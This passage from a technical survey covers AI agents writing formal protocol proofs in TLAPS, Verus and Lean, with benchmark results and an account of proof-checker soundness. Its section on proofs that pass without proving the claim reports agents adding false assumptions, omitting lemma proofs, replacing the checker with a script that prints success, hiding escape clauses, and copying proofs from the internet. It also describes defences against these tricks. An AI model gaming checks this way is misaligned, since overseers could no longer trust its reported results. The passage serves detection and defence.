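Three other protocols already had proofs, but not in TLAPS. Bosco, a Byzantine consensus protocol, had a proof on paper, Sailfish had one in Rocq, and the German cache-coherence protocol had one in Isabelle. Agents proved all the listed properties of these protocols in TLAPS.

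These results do not mean that the corresponding products are free of bugs. The SlateDB proof, for example, covers the repaired model, not the original.

### How attempts fail

Cheng and colleagues sort the failed attempts into six categories:

| Category | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Incomplete proof | 1,455 |
| Whole target handed to the automated provers | 537 |
| Syntax or semantic error | 31 |
| Verification ran out of time | 21 |
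| Forbidden change to the task | 15 |
| Incorrect counterexample | 9 |

An incomplete proof may lack a strong enough invariant or contain correct helper lemmas that together don't prove the target. The table combines all models and effort levels. Four of the 12 combinations proved nothing and account for 840 failed attempts, so the table doesn't show how a strong agent typically fails. Two examples from Astra are more informative.

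The first is OpenAddressing, the hash table. To insert an item, a writer starts at the item's home slot and tries up to `L` slots. If it finds neither the item nor a free slot, it triggers an eviction, which moves entries out of the table into sorted sequences. Astra's max-effort proof of `Consistent`, one of the five targets, has two cases. In one, every item has a different home slot, so each insertion succeeds at the first attempt and no eviction takes place. Astra found an invariant for this case, and TLAPS accepted it.

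The other case covers collisions and evictions, which make the algorithm complicated. Astra cited three invariants it already had, added a comment that the case needs a stronger one, and passed the step to the SMT solver, which failed to prove it. All 50 of Astra's helper lemmas passed, so counting lemmas would have overstated its progress. Sol proved all five targets, but only at max effort, which cost $57 for this specification. At high effort it spent $6 and proved two, like Astra.

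In the second example, Ivy TLB, processors keep copies of the table that maps memory addresses. When one processor changes the table, the others must discard their old copies. Astra proved the safety target but not the liveness target from the previous section, `NonStarvation`, which requires each processor to keep returning to certain points in its program.

A liveness proof needs fairness assumptions, because otherwise the system may simply stop. As Mészáros and colleagues explain, weak fairness means that an action that stays possible must eventually happen. Strong fairness requires this even of an action that is only possible again and again, such as taking a lock that other processors keep taking and releasing. The standard way to use weak fairness is Lamport's rule WF1. To show that `P` leads to `Q` through an action `A`, one proves three conditions:

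```
P /\ [Next]_vars => P' \/ Q'
P /\ <<A>>_vars  => Q'
P => ENABLED <<A>>_vars
```

The first condition is that `P` stays true until `Q` becomes true. The second is that taking `A` makes `Q` true, and the third is that `A` is possible whenever `P` holds. `ENABLED` means that the action can lead to some next state, so the prover must show that suitable new values exist for all the variables.

For the FLASH message in the previous section, one use of this argument is enough. `NonStarvation` needs a chain of such arguments to show that two loops terminate and that other processors release their locks. At max effort, Astra worked on such a proof in separate files and checked some of the steps, but it couldn't prove that the actions in the fairness assumptions were enabled. It then submitted the one-line proof it had written at the start, without this work. At high effort, Astra submitted a proof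 with several steps and a comment saying that loop termination and lock release still had to be proved.

The two submissions are missing much the same argument, but Cheng and colleagues classify the first as handing whole targets to the provers and the second as an incomplete proof. The categories describe what an agent submitted, so they don't always explain why it got stuck. When a proof fails, it is worth reading the agent's comments and scratch files before deciding what to try next.

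### TLA-Verus

*TLA-Verus* uses Verus, a verifier for Rust that lets programmers write the specification, proof and program in the same language and checks the proof with an SMT solver. Strelbytska, Mészáros and colleagues (2026) hope this will eventually connect protocol proofs to running code, but the tasks in *TLA-Verus* currently contain only specifications and proofs. Verus has no built-in temporal logic, so "always" and "eventually" come from a library based on Anvil, an earlier project that verified controllers for Kubernetes, a system that manages clusters of machines.

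The team collected 16,459 pairs of a TLA+ specification and one property from 838 GitHub repositories. They translated the pairs in two ways. One uses TranSpec, a program that applies fixed rules. It has to infer types, which TLA+ doesn't have, and choose triggers, the patterns that determine when the solver applies a statement about all values. The other uses a language-model agent, whose work a second language model reviews.

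TranSpec produced 5,160 usable tasks, and agents running Anthropic's Opus proved 3,094 of them. That is 60% of the tasks, but 19% of the original pairs. The rate depends on the type of property:

| Type of property | Tasks from TranSpec | Proved | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary invariant | 3,440 | 2,245 | 65% |
| Variables keep their types | 858 | 521 | 61% |
| Other safety properties | 50 | 24 | 48% |
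| Liveness | 809 | 304 | 38% |

The agent translator produced 12,352 usable tasks. The team tried to prove 500 of them, chosen from pairs whose TranSpec version they had already proved, and succeeded with 492. Because of that selection, the 98% success rate does not apply to tasks in general.

In both cases, one agent, the prover, writes the proof and runs Verus. It regularly asks for a review from a second agent, which starts without the prover's conversation history. The reviewer is useful because Verus reports which claim failed but gives no counterexample. In one liveness proof, the prover was about to write nearly the same argument around 15 times, and the reviewer told it to write one general lemma instead.

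The median cost of a proof was $1.67 with TranSpec's translation and $2.07 with the agent's, over the 492 pairs proved in both versions. These medians exclude failures. Strelbytska and colleagues put the cost of all proof search at about $13,300, or $3.70 per proof. The agent translations cost another $16,200. These are list prices, but the team used a subscription.

#### What the count leaves open

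The agent translator judged 2,851 pairs unprovable and dropped them. In a critical blog post, Metadata's *TLA-Verus* (2026), Demirbas objects that nothing checks these verdicts. Strelbytska and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't reliably tell a false property from one that is merely hard to prove. TLAPS-Bench avoids the problem by requiring a counterexample. TLA-Verus could do something similar, since TLC can read the original specifications.

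During proof search, the reviewer does check such claims. In one example, the prover claimed that a protocol similar to Raft could have more than one leader in a term, and supplied a ten-step run that ended with two leaders. The reviewer found that the first step was impossible. One action required the set of messages to equal two different sets at once, so with three or more nodes the system could never leave its initial state.

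The prover then proved the property, but the theorem is vacuous. Because of a second contradiction of the same kind, no node in a cluster of two or more can ever become a candidate, so there is never a leader. Strelbytska and colleagues write that the pattern behind the first contradiction recurs in their collection, so an unknown number of the 3,094 proofs may also be vacuous. The team filtered out tasks that Verus accepts without a proof, but that filter wouldn't catch this one, which needed an invariant.

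The translation is another weak point, according to the Metadata post. No proof establishes that the Verus version means the same as the TLA+ original. When the team compared the two translations of some specifications, they found a pair that made opposite claims. In other cases, TranSpec's version left out part of the system's state. Nobody has published an error rate for the whole collection. A Verus proof of a translated property is therefore good evidence about the original, but weaker than a TLAPS proof of the original.

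#### Models from other companies

TLA-Verus compares models from different companies. Strelbytska and colleagues gave eleven models 40 tasks in both translations. The models wrote a proof, received Verus's error messages, and could submit up to ten versions in each of three attempts. They had no other tools.

| Model | Solved, TranSpec version (of 40) | Solved, agent version (of 40) | Cost, TranSpec version |
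|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 40 | 40 | $146 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro (OpenAI) | 40 | 40 | $137 |
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 38 | 39 | $57 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (Anthropic) | 35 | 39 | $293 |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | 33 | 36 | $73 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash (Alibaba) | 32 | 33 | $16 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (OpenAI) | 30 | 30 | $64 |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 21 | 27 | $31 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek) | 7 | 5 | $24 |
| Qwen3.6 35B (Alibaba) | 6 | 1 | $11 |
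| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | $7 |

The team chose the tasks from pairs that Opus had already proved, which gives Claude Opus 5 an advantage. Even so, the top of the table shows that these tasks are now too easy to separate the best models. Terra, the only model in both benchmarks, solved 75% of these tasks in a simple loop, but only 21% of the TLAPS-Bench targets with a full set of tools and maximum effort. The languages and harnesses differ, but harder theorems probably account for most of the gap. A team with a detailed model of a real system should expect results closer to TLAPS-Bench.

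### Can TLAPS prove temporal properties?

Strelbytska and colleagues justify the move to Verus partly by claiming that TLC and TLAPS "cannot provide satisfactory proofs of arbitrary temporal logic properties". Cheng and colleagues reply that this is a misunderstanding of TLAPS, which sends temporal obligations to the prover LS4. Their summary of the claim omits the word "satisfactory", which makes the claim easier to refute.

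The Metadata post gives more detail, but its author also co-wrote *TLAPS-Bench* and so is not neutral. LS4 handles only propositional temporal logic, in which the basic statements are either true or false at each moment. TLAPS therefore replaces the parts of an obligation about sets, numbers and servers with plain symbols before passing it to LS4, a technique called coalescing. Other provers handle those parts separately. WF1 is also available, but according to the post, the real weakness is that TLAPS reasons poorly about `ENABLED`, the third condition of that rule.

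The other side has also put its view more mildly. Mészáros and colleagues wrote in a September 2026 blog post that TLAPS can produce general proofs in some cases, but that its automation is limited, particularly for liveness. The related-work section of the TLA-Verus paper similarly describes TLAPS as effective on safety, and adds that users have to reduce liveness properties to a propositional form.

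The benchmark results fit these milder versions. Sol and Astra proved all eight liveness targets for FLASH in TLAPS at every effort level. The strong claim is therefore wrong if it means that TLAPS can't do such proofs. But no model proved `NonStarvation`, and Astra got stuck on the `ENABLED` conditions that the Metadata post identifies as the weak spot.

It is also unclear whether moving to Verus makes liveness proofs easier. Among the TranSpec tasks, liveness had the lowest success rate of the four types of property. In the comparison of eleven models, Terra solved all ten ordinary invariants in TranSpec's version but only four of the ten liveness properties. The paper doesn't compare Verus with TLAPS on the same specifications, which the Metadata post criticizes. Until someone runs that comparison, the difficulty of liveness proofs is not a good reason to leave TLA+, particularly since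 the translation adds a step that nobody has proved correct.

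## Catching proofs that pass without proving the claim

When GPT-6 Astra couldn't prove the inductive step for Cahill's protocol, it submitted the step anyway, and TLAPS rejected it. This failure is harmless because the unproved step doesn't pass. An agent can also assume a fact it can't prove, leave out the proof of an awkward lemma, or replace the program that reports whether the proof passed. Cheng and colleagues saw agents do all of these in TLAPS-Bench runs.

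An agent can write a proof that passes without proving the claim even if it has no intention to deceive. Developers train language models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that pass an automatic check and so makes them more likely. A trick that passes the check gets the same reward as a real proof. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026), a paper about defects in Lean benchmarks, predicts that provers trained this way will exploit any loophole that raises their reward. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) describes a Lean prover that did so and sorts its fake proofs into nine patterns.

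The task can also push an agent toward cheating. If an agent is told to keep going until the check passes, and it can't prove the theorem, it can comply only by taking a shortcut. According to the Verus project's guide to writing proofs with language models, cheating "happens a lot when the proof task is difficult". In TLAPS-Bench, an agent stuck on a true theorem has no counterexample to submit, so its only honest option is to give up.

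### An assumption that makes the theorem trivial

One agent, working on ZooKeeper's agreement property, wrote this:

```
ASSUME Useful == FALSE
THEOREM Spec => []Agreement
BY Useful
```

The theorem becomes trivial, as it did with the contradictory assumptions earlier, so TLAPS correctly accepts the proof. Anyone who reads the file will notice this assumption. A less obvious one would sound reasonable, such as the one claim about vote counting that the agent had failed to prove.

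The agent can't add an assumption to the read-only files, and TILAPIA also prevents it from changing the wording of the target theorems. In the remaining region, where the agent writes its own lemmas, TILAPIA classifies each new item using SANY, the standard parser and semantic analyser for TLA+. TILAPIA permits definitions, named lemmas and imports from a fixed set of proof libraries, but rejects new assumptions, axioms, constants and variables.

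Definitions are safe because they don't assert anything. Without `ASSUME`, `Useful == FALSE` only gives FALSE a second name, and citing it proves nothing. TLA+ also doesn't let a definition reuse a name that already has a meaning, so the agent can't redefine `Agreement`. Imports need a restriction because an imported module can contain its own assumptions.

A plain text search for `ASSUME` wouldn't work here, because legitimate proofs also use the word often, to introduce the local assumptions of a single step, as in the etcd Raft proof printed earlier. The checker has to distinguish between the two uses.

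### A lemma without a proof

Another agent's proof of one of ZooKeeper's leadership properties relied on a lemma called `NextInv`, the claim that every protocol step preserves the invariant. The agent wrote `PROOF OMITTED` instead of proving the lemma, so it skipped nearly all of the work even though every proof step it did write was valid.

TLAPS allows this on purpose, and it confused people before agents started writing proofs. Helwer (2023), in *Help understanding why this proof validates*, asked the TLA+ mailing list about a small program that finds the largest number in a list. He had written a proof that its variables keep their types, and the command-line program, tlapm, reported that all 8 obligations were proved. He then broke the program on purpose, and tlapm still reported success. The theorem was false even before he broke the program, because after the last pass through the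 loop the counter is one larger than his type condition allows.

The cause was a `QED` step with no proof. TLAPS generates obligations from the proofs it finds, so a step without a proof produces no obligation that could fail. When Helwer split the step into two claims and proved neither, tlapm reported 10 out of 10 obligations proved and exited with a success code. Only the `--summary` option revealed the two missing proofs, with their line numbers. Stephan Merz replied that TLAPS was behaving as intended. The graphical editor colours such steps yellow, but the command-line output omits them by default.

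This design lets people check that an outline holds together before filling it in, and the LMGPA system in an earlier section depended on it. But an agent that reads only the last line of output can report an incomplete proof as finished, whether or not it means to deceive. While building the benchmark, Cheng and colleagues therefore added a strict mode to TLAPS that treats a missing or omitted proof step as an error.

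Strict mode doesn't catch a lemma whose proof is present but fails. TLAPS-Bench verifies each target separately, and a proof may use a lemma whether or not the lemma's own proof succeeds, so the target can still pass. TILAPIA therefore also uses SANY to extract which lemmas each proof cites, and builds a graph of the citations. It accepts a target only if the target's own proof succeeds and TLAPS has proved every lemma that the target depends on, directly or through other lemmas.

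### A worked audit

Here is an invented proof of leader uniqueness with four lemmas. `Inv` contains the first version of the majority and one-vote clauses from the five-server example, which constrains only votes a candidate has already collected. `PTL` calls the temporal prover, and the dots stand for proofs that TLAPS accepts.

```
LEMMA Start == Init => Inv
  ...
LEMMA Deliver == Inv /\ ReceiveVote => Inv'
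  PROOF OMITTED
LEMMA Step == Inv /\ [Next]_vars => Inv'
  ...   \* one case per action; cites Deliver
LEMMA Unique == Inv => LeaderUniqueness
  ...
THEOREM Target == Spec => []LeaderUniqueness
  BY Start, Step, Unique, PTL DEF Spec
```

Without strict mode, tlapm would report that it had proved all the obligations. Checking the three lemmas that `Target` cites wouldn't help either, since each has a proof and every step in it passes. The audit has to follow the citations to the end:

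| Item | Cites | Its own steps | After the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| `Start` | no lemmas | All pass | Proved |
| `Deliver` | no lemmas | There are none | Unproved |
| `Step` | `Deliver` | All pass | Unproved |
| `Unique` | no lemmas | All pass | Proved |
| `Target` | `Start`, `Step`, `Unique` | All pass | Reject |

`Deliver` has no proof, so `Step` is unproved, and so is `Target`. `Start` and `Unique` don't depend on `Deliver`, so the agent can keep them.

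The gap here can't be filled, because `Deliver` is false. As the five-server example showed, a vote still on the network can break this version of the one-vote clause when it arrives.

Suppose the agent now replaces `PROOF OMITTED` with a one-line call to the SMT solver. Strict mode no longer flags the proof. The solver fails on `Deliver`, but a separate check of `Target` still passes, and only the graph connects that failure to `Target`.

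The graph must not contain a cycle either. If two lemmas cite each other, both can pass without being proved. This can't happen within a TLA+ file, because a name must be declared before it is used. Verus lets lemmas call each other, but it requires a quantity that gets smaller with each call, so the chain of calls must end.

### Tampering with the checker

In the third case, the agent replaced tlapm with a short script. The script printed that all 214 obligations were proved and exited with a success code, so the local check passed without verifying anything.

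Preventing this inside the agent's own workspace is hard because the agent needs to run programs and write files there. TILAPIA instead grades each submission in a fresh container, with the original task files and untouched tools, and copies over only the file that contains the proof. The agent can write scripts, wrapper modules and configuration files while working, but none of them reach the grader.

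The fresh container also protects against tampering with TLAPS's saved results. TLAPS records the obligations it has proved so that it can skip them next time. In principle, a doctored record could make it skip obligations it never proved, so the final run should start without one.

*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar method for a benchmark of verified Lean software. The agent can edit a whole repository, but the grader pastes only the text between certain markers into a clean copy. This discards every other edit, including any that weakened a specification or deleted a theorem.

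### Escape clauses in Verus, Lean and Rocq

Other verifiers have their own ways to accept a claim without proof:

| System | Ways to skip a proof | Ways to detect them |
|---|---|---|
| TLAPS | `PROOF OMITTED`, steps without proofs, new `ASSUME` or `AXIOM` | Strict mode, SANY, citation graph |
| Verus | `assume`, `admit`, `external_body`, `axiom` | Comparison with the original file, scan of everything the target uses |
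| Lean | `sorry`, new axioms | `#print axioms`, comparator |
| Rocq | `Admitted`, `admit`, `Axiom`, `Parameter` | `Print Assumptions` |

A checker can't simply ban these features, because they have legitimate uses. In Verus, `external_body` makes the verifier accept a function's stated result without checking its body, which is necessary for hardware or outside libraries. Strelbytska and colleagues therefore reject only markers that the agent added to the original task. A second tool, lynette, compares the structure of the submission with that of the original task and allows only additions, so the agent can't change the specification or the code.

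The Verus guide notes that a text search catches most of the escape clauses, but a careless search is easy to evade. Strelbytska and colleagues list a proof that imports `admit` under the name `shh`, so a search for `admit(` finds nothing. Another hides `assume(false)` inside a macro, a piece of code that expands into other code.

The checker also has to cover lemmas that the agent adds. *SeVerus* (Silva, Afonso and colleagues, 2026) is a Verus benchmark that removes more and more of the supporting lemmas from existing verified projects. Agents then have to write their own, so a list of lemmas from the original project would be incomplete. The checker instead follows the calls in the submission to find everything the target depends on, and searches all of it for escape clauses. It also requires the executable code to remain identical byte for byte.

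Lean and Rocq have the dependency audit built in. Lean's `#print axioms` lists every axiom a theorem depends on, directly or through lemmas, and shows an omitted proof as `sorryAx`. Ye and colleagues accept only the three standard axioms of Lean's logic, unless a curator has approved another for a particular task. Comparator, a tool from the Lean community, applies a similar rule. Rocq's equivalent command is `Print Assumptions`. *Growing an Agent/Prover Interface* (2026) describes a harness that runs it after recompiling the proof in a clean directory. The harness also forbids extra imports, which can hide redefinitions.

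In Lean, an agent can change what a statement means without adding an axiom or editing its text, and an axiom audit won't catch this. Ye and colleagues give the example of declaring a new ordering on decimal numbers in which every comparison is true. Any specification that uses `<=` on those numbers then becomes easy to prove. Their grader uses fixed rules to look for such declarations and passes doubtful ones to a language model.

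A cleverer submission during Vero's development was for a library that finds shortest paths. The agent defined the function as "whatever answer the specification counts as correct", which made the proofs trivial, and attached a real algorithm for the computer to run instead. The proofs therefore didn't cover the code that ran. That code's output matched the reference on all 20,440 test graphs, so ordinary testing wouldn't have found the problem. The grader now rejects any submission whose implementation files use the Lean feature that makes this possible.

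Some harnesses also give the agent the cheat checker. The prompt in *VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025) forbids `assume` and `admit`, and tells the agent to run the checker and fix any illegal changes before finishing. TILAPIA's full check also applies its integrity rules. Agents can then easily notice accidental violations, but an independent check is still needed at the end.

### Keeping the prover away from the merge button

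Software teams usually keep accepted proofs in a shared repository, and an agent with broad permissions could add a proof there itself. TLA-Verus prevents this by giving separate user accounts on the machine to the agent that writes proofs, the agent that reviews them, and the gatekeeper, which is a set of ordinary scripts.

The prover can't read or write the main repository directly. It can submit work to a development branch, ask for a check or a review, and request a merge. The gatekeeper merges only if that exact version has passed the automatic checks and the reviewer has accepted it. The gatekeeper records every verdict in a signed log. Each entry includes a fingerprint of the one before, so deleting an entry leaves a visible break. The prover can read the log but has no access to the signing key.

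The reviewer is also a language model and can be wrong, so the gatekeeper requires a proof to pass the automatic checks as well as the review.

### How often agents do this

TLAPS-Bench's failure table attributes 15 of the 2,068 failed attempts (about 0.7%) to forbidden changes to the task. Cheng and colleagues add that the stronger models, Astra and Sol, rarely make such errors.

That figure covers only final submissions, so it probably understates how often agents try. If an agent's own check shows that TILAPIA has rejected an added assumption, the agent can remove it before submitting. A fake tlapm has no effect on grading, so the attempt would most likely show up as an incomplete proof. The same may be true of an omitted lemma. But some of the 15 may have been honest mistakes.

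Vero reports higher numbers. Its axiom check rejected 368 results, about 1.7% of the total across 2,705 specifications and eight combinations of agent and task mode. Most of them used `native_decide`, a Lean command that settles a claim by running compiled code instead of having Lean's small trusted core check a proof. In one case, GPT-5.5 used it to show that converting each of 58 digits to a character and back returns the same digit. The claim is true and the command is a normal part of Lean, so it is harsh to call this cheating, but anyone who accepts the result also has to trust the compiler.

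GPT-5.5 at extra-high effort was the strongest agent on Vero. Of the specifications it failed to prove, the grader rejected 14% as cheating, or about 2% of all the specifications it had to prove. These rejections seem to include the `native_decide` cases. The rate also partly reflects how hard the agent tried, since weaker agents left most of their unproved specifications blank, and a blank can't be rejected as cheating.

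Silva and colleagues found a different kind of shortcut. In 11 attempts during a preliminary run, GPT-6 Sol downloaded the original project from the internet and copied its proofs. Copying ruins a benchmark's measurements, so the researchers threw out the results and repeated the experiment without network access. But for a team that only wants to know whether its protocol is safe, a copied proof is as good as a new one if it passes the same checks.

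These numbers aren't comparable, because each project counts different things. But they suggest that a team that accepts hundreds of agent-written proofs without such checks should expect a few bad ones.

### Before accepting a proof

A TLAPS proof needs only a few checks, which guard against proofs written dishonestly or carelessly but not against bugs in TLAPS itself.

1. Start from your own copy of the model, the assumptions and the theorem, and add only the agent's proof file.
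2. Confirm that the theorem in that file is word for word the one you asked for.
3. Reject new assumptions, axioms, constants and variables, and any import from outside the libraries you already trust.
4. Run TLAPS on a machine or container that the agent has never been able to change, without saved results from earlier runs.
5. Turn on strict mode. If your version doesn't have it, run tlapm with `--summary` and look for missing proofs.
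6. Follow the citations from the theorem back through every lemma, and make sure that TLAPS proved each one in this run.
7. Give the same procedure a proof that ought to fail, such as one with an omitted lemma, and check that it does.
8. Let a person or a separate program do the merge, using an account the agent can't use.

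## What a TLAPS verdict certifies

A proof can pass every check in the previous section and still be wrong if TLAPS has a bug. The risk depends on how much software processes the written theorem before the message "all obligations proved" appears, and on how much of that software's work anyone rechecks.

### What "all obligations proved" means

If the proof of the theorem `Spec => []LeaderUniqueness` for etcd Raft is complete and every obligation passes, then no behaviour the model allows ever has two leaders in the same term. This holds for any finite set of servers, any other constants that satisfy the stated assumptions, runs of any length, and every order of messages and crashes that the model includes, but it does not cover anything the model leaves out.

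All of this holds only if the trusted base is sound. Cheng and colleagues define it as TLAPS and its backend provers, such as Z3, Isabelle and LS4. In their setup, it should also include the parser SANY, because TILAPIA uses it to reject new assumptions and to trace which lemmas a proof cites. The proof libraries belong in it too, because TILAPIA traces citations only through the theorems in the agent's own file and takes library theorems as given. This is reasonable because, as *TLA Proofs* points out, people who verify a system want to assume well-known mathematics, not prove it again.

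The verdict is also only as good as its weakest obligation. Zhou and Tripakis define an obligation as a goal plus a context, meaning the definitions and assumptions available for proving it. Suppose a claim `F => G` rests on two sub-claims, `A` and `B`. The prover then gets

```
(A /\ B /\ F) => G
```

and each sub-claim has obligations of its own. If a prover wrongly accepts `A`, it can check this formula perfectly correctly and `F => G` can still be false. Schultz's twelve Raft lemmas produced 2,559 obligations, and one wrong answer in the wrong place could undermine the whole proof.

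### The path of one obligation

The last step of the leader-uniqueness proof printed earlier derives `s = t` from two ballots with the same voter and term. TLAPS first parses the file. Its proof manager then works out which facts the step may use, unfolds the definitions that the `BY` clause names, and produces roughly this:

```
ASSUME <<v, currentTerm[s], s>> \in AgBallots,
       <<v, currentTerm[t], t>> \in AgBallots,
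       currentTerm[s] = currentTerm[t],
       \A b, c \in AgBallots :
         b[1] = c[1] /\ b[2] = c[2] => b[3] = c[3]
PROVE  s = t
```

An agent can't make TLAPS accept a fact just by citing it. According to *Simpler Specifications and Easier Proofs of Distributed Algorithms Using History Variables* (2018), if a `BY` clause cites something that isn't already a known fact, TLAPS tries to prove that too, and reports a failure if it can't.

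Next, TLAPS translates the obligation into the solver's language and adds the negation of the goal, here that s and t are different. The solver looks for values that make all of this true at once. If it reports that there are none, TLAPS counts the obligation as proved.

Mistakes are possible at every stage, but many of them only cause true claims to fail:

| Stage | Mistake that only blocks a proof | Mistake that could let a false claim through |
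|---|---|---|
| Parser | Rejects a valid formula | Reads a formula as a different one |
| Proof manager | Leaves out a fact the step cites | Adds a fact nobody proved, or changes the goal |
| Translation | Omits a true axiom | Includes a false axiom |
| Backend prover | Runs out of time | Reports a proof that doesn't exist |

The proof manager is easy to overlook because it seems to do only bookkeeping. But *TLA Proofs* warns that soundness depends on parts of it, and gives the example of replacing `(a + b)'` with `a' + b'`. To see why this matters, recall the toy model in which x goes up by 2 and the property is "x is not 7". The inductive step is

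```
x # 7 /\ x' = x + 2 => x' # 7
```

which is false, because x can be 5. If the proof manager had a bug that dropped the primes, the goal would become `x # 7`, which is already one of the assumptions. Every inductive step of every protocol would then pass, and the solver would have done nothing wrong.

The translation is harder to get right. TLA+ has no types, but an SMT solver needs to know which values are integers, so TLAPS uses axioms to describe sets, functions, records and tuples to the solver. *Encoding TLA+ set theory into many-sorted first-order logic* (2015) argues that the method is sound because these axioms are theorems in Isabelle's version of TLA+. Other axioms equate TLA+ arithmetic with the solver's integer arithmetic. The encoding omits the axiom that two sets with the same elements are equal, so the solver may fail to prove some true claims, but the omission doesn't let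 it prove false ones.

This argument covers the axioms but not the code that produces them. *Encoding TLA+ proof obligations safely for SMT* (Defourné, 2024) argues that this code had become too complex and presents a simpler translation, designed to make TLAPS easier to trust. The new translation performs about as well as the old one and is included in TLAPS.

### Which answers Isabelle can recheck

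A TLAPS verdict originally depended on much less software. In 2008, TLAPS had only two backends, Zenon and Isabelle. Whenever Zenon found a proof, it wrote a script that the proof manager sent to Isabelle to check (*A TLA+ Proof System*, 2008). A bug in Zenon's search could therefore make a false obligation pass only if Isabelle had a bug too.

SMT solvers changed this. In 2010, Chaudhuri and colleagues listed them among the backends whose answers Isabelle could not check, and planned to replace these with backends whose answers it could check. *TLA Proofs* repeated the plan. The 2015 paper on the encoding described the solvers as "temporarily" part of the trusted base, until Isabelle could rebuild the proofs that many of them can output. In 2026, Cheng and colleagues still counted Z3 as trusted.

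| Backend | Typical use | Recheck in Isabelle |
|---|---|---|
| Isabelle | Steps that need its proof methods | Already an Isabelle proof |
| Zenon | First-order logic | Optional |
| SMT solvers, such as Z3 | Most steps, especially arithmetic | Planned, but normally not done |
| LS4 | Temporal steps | Normally not done |

It isn't clear how well the optional recheck still works. An architecture diagram in Kuppe's slides *TLA+* (2023) includes a box labelled "certify proof (optional)". The TLAPS-Bench paper doesn't mention this step, so it is safest to assume that nobody has rechecked its agent-written proofs in Isabelle.

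Rechecking Zenon's answers wouldn't cover much of a typical proof anyway. *Supplementary material on the design of TLAPS* describes the SMT backend as the main workhorse. For Raft, the table in *Towards Autonomous Protocol Proofs* gives results from a fresh run for five of the twelve lemmas, with 855 obligations in total. The proof manager settled 538 of these by itself, SMT solvers proved 313, and Zenon proved two. The table doesn't account for the remaining two.

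The verdict also depends on the proof manager's handling of the 538 obligations. Most of them are probably trivial, such as a goal that is already among the assumptions, but TLAPS still has to identify them correctly as trivial.

### Known faults in TLAPS

While preparing the MongoDB specification for TLAPS-Bench, Cheng and colleagues found that TLAPS expanded one definition incorrectly. It was part of a recursive function that lists every ordering of a set `ss`:

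```
LET ps == [x \in ss |->
             {Append(sq, x) : sq \in perms[ss \ {x}]}]
IN  UNION {ps[x] : x \in ss}
```

For each element x, the recursive function takes all orderings of the other elements and adds x to the end of each. The fault came from `ps`, a local name defined with `LET` inside the function. The team avoided the fault by replacing `ps` with its definition, which doesn't change the function's meaning.

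The paper doesn't describe the wrong expansion or say whether it could have made a false theorem pass. In principle, such a fault could. If the function returned too few orderings, a theorem about all orderings would not cover them all. If it returned extra ones, a theorem that a suitable ordering exists would be too easy to prove. No published agent proof is affected, because no model proved the MongoDB theorem even after the fix.

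A second fault appears in TLAPS's list of known limitations. `tlapm` accepts certain declarations inside an `ASSUME`, such as `NEW VARIABLE` and `NEW ACTION`, but doesn't handle them correctly. The list doesn't explain what goes wrong. If TLAPS treated a new variable as a constant, for example, it could wrongly prove that the variable never changes. However, the list is at least partly out of date, because it also describes `ENABLED` as unsupported, and Sol's liveness proof for FLASH uses it. An auditor can search for these `ASSUME` declarations and treat any proof that contains them with suspicion.

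The third case, which may not be a fault, is the conflict mentioned earlier between an Apalache counterexample and a claimed TLAPS proof, which Cao (2025) reported on the mailing list. Stephan Merz asked Cao to check whether the current version of TLAPS still accepted the proof and, if so, to report a bug. The thread ends without an answer. The cause could be a bug in either tool, a difference between the two models, or a claim about the proof that was never true.

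None of these is a confirmed case of TLAPS accepting a false theorem. Cheng and colleagues also mention fixing other bugs in TLAPS but don't list them, so we can't tell whether any affected soundness.

Chaudhuri and colleagues wrote in 2010 that a wrong or incomplete specification is far more likely to cause a system error than a bug that makes TLAPS accept an invalid proof. Later evidence supports them. The benchmark project that found this one expansion fault also found 46 issues in the specifications.

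### Rerunning a proof from nothing

The results that TLAPS saves help a great deal while an agent is working, because the agent can change one step without proving a thousand others again. TILAPIA also keeps saved results when it resumes an interrupted run.

The disadvantage of saved results is that "proved" may mean "proved at some point, by some version". Seven of the twelve rows in Schultz's table give "cached" instead of a proving time. Five of those rows also attribute every obligation to SMT, which can't be right if the proof manager handles trivial ones as it does elsewhere. Saved results are therefore a poor record of how TLAPS proved something, though this doesn't cast doubt on the proofs themselves. If an old version of TLAPS had a soundness bug, its saved results could also remain in use after the bug was fixed.

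A complete rerun is usually quick. The five lemmas with fresh results took about 21 seconds of prover time in total. The simplest method is to copy only the source files into an empty directory in a new container and run the full check there.

Reproducing someone else's result requires matching tool versions, because a new solver release may search in a different order and fail on a step that used to pass. TILAPIA therefore pins the versions of TLAPS, SANY and the model checkers. Its work budgets for SMT calls, up to `SMTT("r30")`, also make reruns more predictable. They don't affect soundness, because running out of budget can only make a step fail.

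But pinning the versions also keeps their bugs. After reproducing a result, it is worth running the proof again with the latest TLAPS, as Merz asked Cao to do, or with a different SMT solver, since TLAPS supports several. If the second run passes, the result is less likely to be due to a bug in one solver. A mistake in the proof manager would affect both runs, however, and a mistake in the translation might too. If the second run fails, the theorem may still be true, because the other solver may be worse at that kind of step.

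Checking the finished invariant with Apalache is more independent, because Apalache doesn't use the TLAPS proof manager. A counterexample would mean something is wrong, though someone would still have to find out which tool was at fault.

### How Lean, Rocq and Verus compare

Lean and Rocq turn every proof, however an agent found it, into a detailed proof object, and a small program called the kernel checks each step of that object. Even if the search is complicated and buggy, the kernel should reject a wrong result. TLAPS has no equivalent check for most obligations.

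Verus is closer to TLAPS because it also relies on an SMT solver's answers. Its trusted base includes the solver and the translation into the solver's language, so a protocol proof moved from TLAPS to Verus still depends on large trusted programs.

A small kernel can still have bugs, and Lean had several in the summer of 2026. The notes for version 4.32.1 (Lean, 2026) describe a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. A malicious program running in the same process as the kernel could use the bug to prove anything. It didn't affect users who checked proofs with comparator, the tool mentioned in the previous section.

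Three days after that release, Ramana Kumar published an incorrect, AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. Lean's kernel and nanoda, an independent Lean checker written in Rust, both accepted it because it exploited a different bug in each.

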